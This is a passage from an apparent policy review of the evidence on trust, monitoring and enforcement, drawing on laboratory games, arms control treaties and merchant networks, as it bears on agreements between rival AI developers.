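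Balliet and Van Lange combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 countries and found that punishment raised contributions more where trust was high. The effect was 1.12 standard deviations in Denmark and 1.76 in the Netherlands, but almost zero in Russia. In some countries, participants also punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves. Some researchers had expected threats to matter most in low-trust societies, arguing that people there contribute only under threat. Others argued that punishment itself depends on trust, because people have to count on each other to punish free riders, and free riders have to feel guilty instead of angry.

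This is the best laboratory evidence that trust and enforcement strengthen each other, but it is not very strong. Trust explained only 11 percent of the variation in results. Twelve of the 18 countries supplied one study each, and punishment did not help in Saudi Arabia, although people there reported fairly high trust. The trust scores came from a survey question about whether most people can be trusted, not from A's estimate of B. The relationship held after controlling for wealth, democracy and several other differences between countries.

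Balliet and Van Lange measured contributions, but a group can contribute more and still earn less. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measured both contributions and earnings. They recruited 7,100 people to play 180 versions of the game, each with and without punishment, and varied 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether players could chat. In the first, broader set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But it lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes fully. In the second set, average earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and the fall could have been due to chance. The effect varied widely between versions, with earnings falling from 0.72 to 0.40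 in one and rising from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

Alsobay and colleagues found that whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would be worthwhile. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. The cost of punishing and the size of the penalty made little difference. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results, and the academics were no more accurate than the laypeople. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, rivals would benefit more from setting up a regular way to discuss suspicious findings than from negotiating a heavy penalty.

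### Control can reduce effort and trust

People who face a fine can still misbehave and pay it, but control removes that option. In *Distrust* (2004), later published as *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld paired a principal, who resembles an employer, with an agent, who resembles a worker. The agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a minimum. Most principals set no minimum, and on average they received more than those who did.

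A minimum forces selfish agents to give something, but it may also offend generous ones. Suppose that without a minimum, four out of ten agents would give nothing and six would give 30 points each, for an average of 18. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish four give 10 each. If the other six take offence and give only 20 each, the average falls to 16 and control backfires. If they give 25 each, the average rises to 19 despite the offence.

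*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four replications of the versions with low and medium minimums, with 476 people in all. The replications largely confirmed that control has hidden costs and suggested that it reliably irritates some people, but the costs were usually too small to cancel out its benefits.

Some of the damage from control may appear only after the control ends. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan's *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002) compared people dealing with a partner under binding and non-binding contracts. When a partner cooperated under a binding contract, people credited the contract, so they had little reason to trust the partner once the contract was gone. Under a non-binding contract they credited the partner, which is a better basis for trust.

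In three experiments reported in *Undermining Trust and Cooperation* (2006), Laetitia Mulder and colleagues found that people who had played under a fine for defecting trusted their group less after the fine was removed than people who had never had one. When trust had been high to start with, they also cooperated less.

This is compatible with what Balliet and Van Lange found, because they measured cooperation while people could still punish. Fines can work well in a trusting group and still leave its members trusting each other less once the fines are removed. Similarly, if an AI agreement's inspections lapsed after two years, for example because a new government stopped paying for them, A and B might trust each other less than if they had never had inspectors.

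### When control looks like an accusation

In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, a principal who sets a minimum restricts only the agent, who can easily read it as a sign of distrust. When later experimenters made the same minimum bind both parties, it no longer made agents less willing to contribute. A rule that applies to everyone doesn't imply distrust of any one person. It probably also helps if the parties choose the rule themselves, as Ostrom's most successful groups did, although those groups may have been unusual.

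This favours A and B agreeing to identical inspections of both sides before either is under suspicion. If A demanded to inspect B after hearing a rumour, B would have more reason to take offence, even if the inspectors had the same powers.

Much of this research, however, studies minimum requirements and binding contracts, which remove a choice, rather than monitoring, which only reports on it. B could still cheat under inspection, so its compliance provides some evidence about B that compliance with an unbreakable contract would not.

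*Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (2021) offers more hopeful evidence about monitoring. In its experiment, 176 students in Birmingham played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other could check that move before replying. Pairs cooperated more often when the first player could find out afterwards whether the second had checked. Someone who plans to cheat anyway has no reason to check, so a player who checks will probably cooperate if the other does. First players could therefore take checking as a sign of a partner worth cooperating with, rather than as an insult.

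### A race in which everyone can see everything

Few experiments imitate a technology race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest. Its 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever got furthest won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. This risk increased with the number of times the player had chosen unsafe development.

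After every round, each player saw the other's choice, earnings, risk and position, which is better information than any inspector is likely to provide about a real AI company. Players still often chose unsafe development, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Judging by the payoffs, two players who both stayed safe throughout would have earned more on average than two who both raced when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent.

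The results did not support the researchers' predictions that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 and that their general attitude to risk would matter. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor they found was the rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen safe development and was level with the rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. The researchers caution that this is a correlation and doesn't establish cause and effect.

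These players could see each other but could not talk, make an agreement or impose a fine. They could respond to unsafe development only by copying it. When players have good information but no agreement, bad behaviour may therefore spread as easily as good behaviour. It is unknown whether a promise would have broken the pattern, and the researchers list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdown among the things to test next.

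### From participants to companies and states

Ostrom's participants took home $15 to $25, and no experiment can reproduce the stakes of an AI race, but she did vary the temptation by changing how many tokens each member could invest. With 10 tokens each, talking before every round brought the yield to 99 percent of the maximum. With 25 tokens, each member could do more damage, and the same amount of talking brought the yield to only 73 percent. Ostrom compares the increase in tokens to giving villagers chainsaws instead of handsaws. If the trend continues at much higher stakes, talk alone would protect an agreement between frontier developers far less well than it did in her laboratory.

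Participants also decide for themselves, whereas companies and states decide through many people. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed experiments comparing groups with individuals and found that groups generally compete harder against each other than individuals do. Judging a counterpart's character is also less useful when that person can be replaced. If A's chief executive correctly decides that B's is honest, A still doesn't know what B's board or next chief executive will do.

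Companies have some advantages over the participants in laboratory experiments. Most participants are anonymous strangers who meet for about an hour, while AI executives have dealt with each other for years and expect to continue, more like the fishers and farmers in Ostrom's field studies. Balliet and Van Lange found that punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group and played more rounds. But antitrust law makes companies wary of the regular private conversations that helped so much in the laboratory.

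Laboratory games differ from AI agreements most in what the parties can see. In the standard games, players get accurate information after every round about what the others contributed, or at least whether the total is too high. A developer might wait months to learn of a forbidden run and then be unsure what it had found. Almost all the laboratory evidence that people can manage without penalties comes from games that provided this monitoring automatically. States that signed arms control treaties had to build their own monitoring or do without it.

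## The record of treaties with and without verification

Disarmament agreements usually provide for monitoring. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Monitoring provisions* (2016), she reports that 60 percent of the agreements provide for monitoring, including 89 percent of the disarmament agreements but none of the monetary ones. She explains that states tend to set up monitoring when they would otherwise be unsure how the others were behaving. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of the same book, reports that 63 percent of the disarmament agreements involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring.

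Formal penalties are much rarer. Only about one-sixth of security agreements contain a punishment clause, compared with almost half of economic agreements, according to Koremenos's chapter *Punishment provisions* (2016). A state that catches a rival cheating can still rearm, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, whether or not the text mentions it. Koremenos treats such informal punishment as a partial substitute for written clauses.

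These figures count what treaties contain, not whether they work. The best-known arms agreements differ in what the parties promised, what they could see of each other and what happened:

| Agreement | Promise | What the others could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | No nuclear tests | Large explosions, but not preparations for them | The Soviet Union resumed testing at two days' notice |
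| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Almost nothing inside laboratories | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then only national intelligence | 2,692 missiles destroyed, then a Russian violation and the treaty's end |
| START I, 1991, and New START, 2010 | Limits on long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites | Deep cuts, then a Russian suspension in 2023 |
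| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991–92 | Removal of most short-range nuclear weapons from service | Some movements, but no warhead counts | Large cuts, with some Russian pledges unconfirmed |
| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Nuclear technology for peaceful use only | Each other's nuclear sites and materials | No known breach |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons | Declared sites, and others on request | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but Syria cheated |

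### Promises without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members who suspect a breach have to raise it with each other or with the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons work behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected a weapons accident, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no foreign inspector could visit the site. Proof came only when two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. The first defection came 14 years after the convention took effect in 1975. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the case exposed the weakness of relying on members' own reports.

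Without inspectors, the United States also got little credit for its restraint. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were hiding a programme too. That belief was convenient for people who made such weapons, and inspections might not have changed it, but without them the Americans had no good way to prove it wrong.

The nuclear test moratorium failed even though its members could see violations almost at once. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. Nobody could hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, and for almost three years none of the three set one off. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced it would resume. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United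 States tested underground within weeks but needed until April 1962 to restart atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said the country would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

The Soviet Union arguably broke no binding promise by resuming nuclear tests, since President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing. The moratorium's weakness was that preparing to test was legal and easy to hide, so detecting a test immediately did not help much when the other side had already spent months preparing for it.

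Other agreements without inspectors have held up better, mostly where the forbidden thing was large and slow to build. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the great powers' warships, and each government relied on spies and newspapers to detect violations. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the treaties with suppressing naval competition until the mid-1930s. Cheating on size was common, however, and spies who could count ships had no way to weigh them. According to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent over their announced size, and two American aircraft carriers were also overweight. Governments kept to the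 limits roughly to the extent that their rivals could detect violations, which was enough while nobody could win a war with the hidden tonnage.

The best case for restraint without inspection came at the end of the Cold War. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made matching pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The pledges involved no treaty and no inspection. By the middle of 1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and Russia had collected the Soviet Union's short-range warheads from the other former republics. The two sides took many thousands of weapons out of service, faster than any negotiated treaty had.

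Both governments had their own reasons to do this. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted nuclear artillery shells scattered among new states and rebellious army units. Each side also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so it would have lost little if the other had cheated. In assurance-game terms, complying while the other side cheated was not much worse than mutual cheating, so each side needed little trust in the other.

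It is also unclear how fully Russia complied. US officials later complained that it had not carried out all its pledges, but they could not prove this because they had never counted its warheads. The withdrawals show that states can make large cuts quickly on trust when both want them, but they are weaker evidence that such promises hold when one side changes its mind. According to CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many American supporters of binding treaties drew a more hopeful lesson, and during the 1990s they came to favour voluntary transparency and joint projects to secure Soviet weapons as a faster way to reduce shared nuclear dangers.

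### Treaties with inspectors

The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. US intelligence later detected Russian flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile, which had begun around 2008. The US government publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and went on to deploy the missile. The United States tried talks and sanctioned two Russian firms, then left the treaty in 2019.

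So detection worked, though slowly, but enforcement failed. The only severe penalty the United States could impose was to build such missiles itself, which meant giving up the agreement. Continued inspections might have shortened the delay, but it is not clear that they would have saved the treaty. President Putin had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building.

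START I, which took effect in 1994, used satellites, routine and short-notice inspections, and round-the-clock monitoring at certain facilities, where inspectors could check any vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile. Its successor, New START, dropped the round-the-clock monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because the monitoring was expensive and the United States and Russia had come to trust each other more. If so, years of inspection had built enough trust that the two countries needed less monitoring.

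That trust did not last. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads and missiles, but neither could visit the other's bases to confirm its warhead numbers. The treaty expired in February 2026. The parties had already abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, credits all three with having made the security environment more predictable. Three decades of inspections gave each side good information about the other's weapons, but the two governments came into conflict over other issues.

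The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most ambitious inspection system of the treaties that ban a whole type of weapon. Its inspectors routinely visit declared sites. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the accused member cannot refuse it. By 2023, members had destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

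Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces continued to use chemical weapons, including against civilians. Investigators from the convention's own organisation established this, and in 2021 the other members imposed a mild penalty by suspending Syria's voting rights. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and a right to inspect anywhere deters little if everyone expects that nobody will use it. Governments may fear that a search that found nothing would embarrass them, or that the target would demand one in return.

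### Former rivals who inspected each other

Argentina and Brazil are the clearest example of monitoring and trust growing together. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilians returned to power, the presidents began to show each other their nuclear facilities. In 1987 Argentina's Raúl Alfonsín took Brazil's José Sarney to a uranium enrichment plant that Argentina had built in secret. Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's enrichment work before announcing it publicly.

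Formal inspections came later. In 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. They also admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and by 1998 both had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kydd's theory predicts that showing a rival a secret plant will build trust, since a government with a weapons programme would risk more by doing so. The inspections then turned one-off gestures by two presidents into a routine that continued under their successors.

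The inspectors had a fairly easy task, however. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb yet, neither urgently threatened the other, and their new civilian governments wanted closer trade and tighter control over their own armed forces. The two countries might have become friendly without ABACC. Comparing their experience with that of the United States and Russia suggests that inspections can strengthen trust between governments that want better relations, but cannot preserve a relationship the governments no longer want to improve.

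### Why states keep most of their promises

Scholars of international law disagree about what makes states comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties, though they acknowledge that nobody can prove this statistically. A state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests. Once it has signed, its officials follow the rules by routine, because weighing the pros and cons each time would waste effort. Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violations are infrequent. More often, states fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or skill to do what they promised, or the change takes time. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts, mostly because poorer countries could not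 collect the data.

On this view, sanctions are usually the wrong remedy. Its proponents, later called the managerial school, prefer technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more transparency. They do not object to monitoring, and Chayes and Chayes argue elsewhere that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even if no one imposes a penalty.

Downs and colleagues reply that compliance is high because most treaties require little. They compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes, because they have switched to easier music. They measure difficulty by depth, or how substantive a treaty is. For example, the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent by 1985.

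Downs and colleagues also use a model to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. The deeper the cut, the more each gains by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation for two periods, the countries can sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even if it loses that cooperation forever, they can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. The exact numbers depend on the assumed payoffs, but the relationship matters for any agreement with a temptation to cheat. Trade rules have developed roughly as the model predicts. When states agreed on deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that lost a dispute to block retaliation.

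A review of many treaties by Hoffman and colleagues is less direct evidence. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, they found that treaties outside trade and finance had often fallen short of their aims, and that enforcement was the main design feature negotiators could change to make a treaty more effective.

The arms control cases support each side on different points. The destruction of chemical weapons fits Chayes and Chayes's argument well. Russia and the United States missed the final deadline of 2012 by five and eleven years, because destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive. Nobody punished them, and both finished. But neither ambiguity nor lack of skill explains Biopreparat, the Russian cruise missile or the gas attacks in Syria. Those were deliberate violations of promises that required the violator to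 give up something it wanted.

Both sides of the debate over verification can cite the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one 700 kilometres from the nearest border, facing across Siberia. For years it maintained that the radar was for tracking satellites, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes stress that the treaty remained in force throughout, because one radar did not threaten American security. They also report that the United States made progress on future arms agreements conditional on resolving the issue, a form of enforcement that the treaty did not provide for. Earlier Soviet radars had been built as far as 400 kilometres inside the border, which was arguably legal, and some observers thought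 that the lack of an American protest had encouraged the Soviets to go further.

The INF and START treaties are a problem for the theory of Downs and colleagues, because both made deep cuts without formal penalties. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may have been close to what its leaders wanted by then. That may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because if a treaty works without enforcement, one can always suspect that it required less than it seemed to.

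From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for over two decades discharges far exceeded the limit. In 1978 governments instead required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that the water a ship carried for balance did not mix with oil. Inspectors could see the tanks in port, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry. Because inspectors could easily check the new rule and ports could enforce it, this case doesn't show how much verification and enforcement each contributed.

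### Why proof of compliance is hard to give

States limit few of their weapons, even though inspections help so much. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could reassure its rival by letting it inspect any site. In their view, states refuse because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

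In their model, state B could secretly arm and state A wants to prevent it. In each period, B's secret effort succeeds with probability q. If it does not succeed, A detects it with probability m. V is the value that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, all of which A could offer B as a reward for complying. G is what B gains by becoming armed, c is the cost of trying, and d is again the weight on the next period. B complies if the reward it risks losing is at least as large as its expected gain from cheating:

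d × (q + m(1 − q)) × V ≥ d × q × G − c

With d = 0.99, V = 5, G = 40 and c = 0.5, A has to detect B's secret effort at least 26 percent of the time if that effort has a 5 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 10 percent, the minimum rises to 67 percent. A weapon that B can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring than one that is slow to build, such as a battleship.

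This sets a minimum for how much A has to see. There is also a maximum, because the more A learns about B's defences, the more A gains by attacking or by racing ahead with what it knows. The states can agree on a level of inspection only if the minimum is below the maximum. Otherwise, no level satisfies both, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. Sometimes satellites or spies provide enough information that B doesn't have to admit inspectors. The naval treaties and SALT I worked this way.

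Britain between the world wars shows how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can prevent a deal. France would not agree to limit armies and air forces without inspections, because factories could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers and spies could not easily tell the difference. The British had seen inspections work in defeated Germany, but the Admiralty warned that its own stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Inspectors would also have shown France how little Britain's promise to defend it was worth. The great powers limited their warships but never reached a deal on armies and air forces.

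In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. After 1991 the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. He had suspended them by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and inspectors would have had to search the palaces where he slept. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The US government took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons. Nuclear inspectors often treat a refusal as a warning sign, and it can be a useful one, but here it misled the Americans because Saddam was hiding details of his own security.

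Sometimes negotiators can design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. In the first INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty let inspectors monitor the exit of one missile plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. US officials knew that the Soviet Union might be able to hide some violations, but accepted this because they would probably detect any violation large enough to matter.

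Deciding how much uncertainty to accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), neither number came from a technical expert. Scientists could estimate how often an underground test might be mistaken for an earthquake, but not how much of that risk a government should accept. The two countries did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year still allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

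The trade-off also depends on the technology. Daley uses Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has no civilian use and does not move, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. This helps explain why later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, although governments also disagreed over export controls. Daley places large AI data centres between the two because they are easy to find but serve many purposes at once.

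Coe and Vaynman's account fits these cases well, but they chose the cases themselves, and other explanations remain possible. Some American leaders, for example, wanted nuclear superiority and used doubts about verification as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman reply that such hawks have influence only because good inspections are so hard to accept. Their model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They say a modest rate would not change the results much, while a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain, as it does in the cartel model. A neutral inspector that reported only whether a state was complying could in principle avoid the trade-off, but both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep spies out.

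### What the treaties on record leave out

Inspected and uninspected treaties are hard to compare because states choose which to sign. A government that plans to comply has less to fear from inspectors and will admit them more readily, so inspected treaties could have a good record even if the inspections had no effect. But states also insist on inspections when they expect a strong temptation to cheat, which would make inspected treaties look worse than they are.

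Comparing treaties signed by the same government rules out differences in governments' general respect for treaties as an explanation. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat was still developing biological weapons that nobody could inspect. But missiles also mattered less to Soviet leaders by then, and biological weapons were much easier to hide, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the inspectors.

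Secret violations also bias the record in favour of treaties without monitoring. If Pasechnik and Alibek had not defected and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, historians might still list the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Russia's share of the 1991–92 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons may look better than it was for the same reason.

The largest gap in this record is the agreements that states never made. The great powers did not limit their bombers in the 1920s, and the superpowers did not ban underground nuclear tests in 1963. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, before satellites were good enough to check it. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

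## The record of close-knit trades, industries and cartels

Governments that sign arms treaties are often enemies, while firms in the same trade may deal with each other every week. Firms in some trades have kept their promises for generations with little help from courts or inspectors. These trades are the best evidence for the idea that a few companies could rely on trust.

The idea owes much to the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California, for *Order without Law* (1991). The law on who had to pay for damage by stray cattle varied across the county, but the neighbours mostly ignored it. They expected owners to control their animals, and kept a rough mental account of favours and damage. An owner who didn't cooperate faced complaints, then gossip, and at worst threats against the cattle. Ellickson's central thesis, according to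 Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, is that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' welfare.

Ellickson calls a group close-knit when informal power is widely spread among its members and the information they need to control each other circulates easily. This definition requires a kind of monitoring, since members have to find out what the others are doing, but it doesn't require them to like each other. The group's norms need not help outsiders. Nineteenth-century whalers, another of Ellickson's examples, had clear rules about which ship owned a harpooned whale, but none that limited how many whales they killed.

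Large companies can behave in a similar way. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly about manufacturing in Wisconsin. One packaging company sampled its orders from four years and found that 60 to 75 percent had no agreed terms or no binding contract. All ten purchasing agents he asked about cancelling orders expected to pay only the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers he asked about lawsuits had been involved in a contract case that went through trial.

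These companies had other ways to protect themselves. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years, and they gossiped about bad suppliers at trade association meetings. Some buyers sent graded "report cards" to their suppliers' top management. Buyers could also test most products on arrival and order the same part from two suppliers, so they soon noticed a broken promise and could usually cope with it. Some businessmen disliked detailed contracts because they implied distrust and encouraged the other side to do only what the contract required. Falk and Kosfeld later found the same reaction to control in laboratory experiments.

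Macaulay's companies could still sue if a dispute became serious enough. Richman's *Norms and Law* distinguishes such cases, where custom works partly because legal rights back it, from those where people keep order without usable law. Rival states, and companies with an agreement that no court would enforce, are closer to the second kind.

### Diamonds sold on a handshake

A dealer who buys diamonds on credit can fly abroad with the stones and sell them there. Richman argues in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* that the trade had to develop its own means of enforcement because no court could reliably make such a buyer pay. Sellers can't simply insist on cash, because many buyers need credit until they have cut and sold the stones.

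*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes trading and admission at the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which had 2,000 members. Two dealers made a binding deal by shaking hands and saying "mazel u'broche", a traditional wish for luck and blessing. Applicants needed two years in the industry, and the club posted their pictures for ten days so that members could object. New members then spent two years on probation.

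Members of the diamond club had to take disputes to its own arbitrators instead of the courts. They filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 went to judgment. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the matter secret. If the loser had not paid within ten working days, the club posted the member's picture on its wall and informed the world's other diamond exchanges, which had agreed to enforce its judgments.

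Bernstein explains the system in terms of a "reputation bond", the future profit a dealer would lose by breaking a promise. Suppose a dealer earns $100,000 a year in the trade and could earn $40,000 elsewhere. At a discount rate of 10 percent, staying in the trade indefinitely is worth $600,000 more than leaving it ($60,000/0.10). The dealer would lose money by running off with a $200,000 parcel, but not with a $1 million one. The bond also depends on how widely news of the theft spreads. If only a quarter of the dealer's trading partners heard about it and stopped dealing, the dealer would lose $25,000 a year, and the bond would shrink to $250,000.

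The bond also shrinks as retirement approaches. With one year left, it is worth about $55,000. Richman's *Community Enforcement of Informal Contracts* argues that family solves this problem, because dealers who hope to pass on a good name to their children have a reason to stay honest until their last sale. Many of the trade's cutters and brokers were also ultra-Orthodox Jews, who would have lost their place in a religious community as well as their income by cheating.

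When gossip could not reveal cheating, the dealers used physical checks. A broker could tell a seller that a buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. Because the seller would have had trouble finding out, buyers put the stone in an envelope, wrote the terms of their offer on it and signed across the seal. The club also punished false accusations. When a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, the arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to charity.

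Dealers sealed deals with a handshake, but Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* (2017) describes them as "quite untrusting" and dependent on the trade's institutions. A seller could still count on being paid because the buyer had so much to lose by not paying.

Exclusion works only if individual members also want to avoid the person the group condemns, so the club could not use it for every purpose. In the early 1980s it expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for publicly insulting the industry but really, Bernstein writes, because members opposed the price list he published. Rapaport had not broken any contracts, so other dealers had little reason to avoid him. The club later readmitted him, and he became one of its arbitrators.

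From the 1980s, Indian entrepreneurs from a small religious community, the Jains of Palanpur, built a diamond-cutting industry that by 2008 polished nine out of ten of the world's diamonds. They brought their own family networks, which shows that trade based on personal ties can spread internationally. But dealers in different communities had fewer ties to each other, and Richman expected further globalisation to test the system severely. The system had lasted for centuries, but by the time of Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017), trust among diamond merchants had eroded and they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

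American cotton merchants and mills have also had their own arbitration system since the mid-1800s, according to Bernstein's *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001). Their first response to a breach was often mild. Bernstein reports that a firm might refuse to deal with the offender for a while or spread a little negative gossip, and then start cooperating again. Mild penalties do less harm than harsh ones when the accused turns out to be innocent.

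### Merchants who could not watch their agents

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods across the Mediterranean for agents to sell. A merchant in Cairo could not see what price an agent in Sicily had obtained. The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition whose members would all stop doing business with an agent who cheated any one of them.

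Suppose an agent serves five merchants equally and cheats one of them. If only the victim stops hiring the agent, the agent loses a fifth of the business, but if all five do, the agent loses all of it. Merchants can trust an agent with a much more valuable cargo when cheating risks the larger loss, but this requires the other four to hear about the cheating and believe it.

The traders' letters, preserved in a Cairo synagogue, suggest that they did pass on such news. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) reports that about 15 percent of the letters' content concerned other traders' behaviour. He also found that 71 percent of the traders who appear repeatedly acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in twelfth-century Genoa. A trader who cheated as an agent could therefore also lose money as a merchant, because other traders would withhold what they owed him.

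Greif describes the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another trader's money. Abūn complained that his correspondents were ashamed to receive his letters. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If she is right, he suffered a heavy penalty under this system even though he was cleared.

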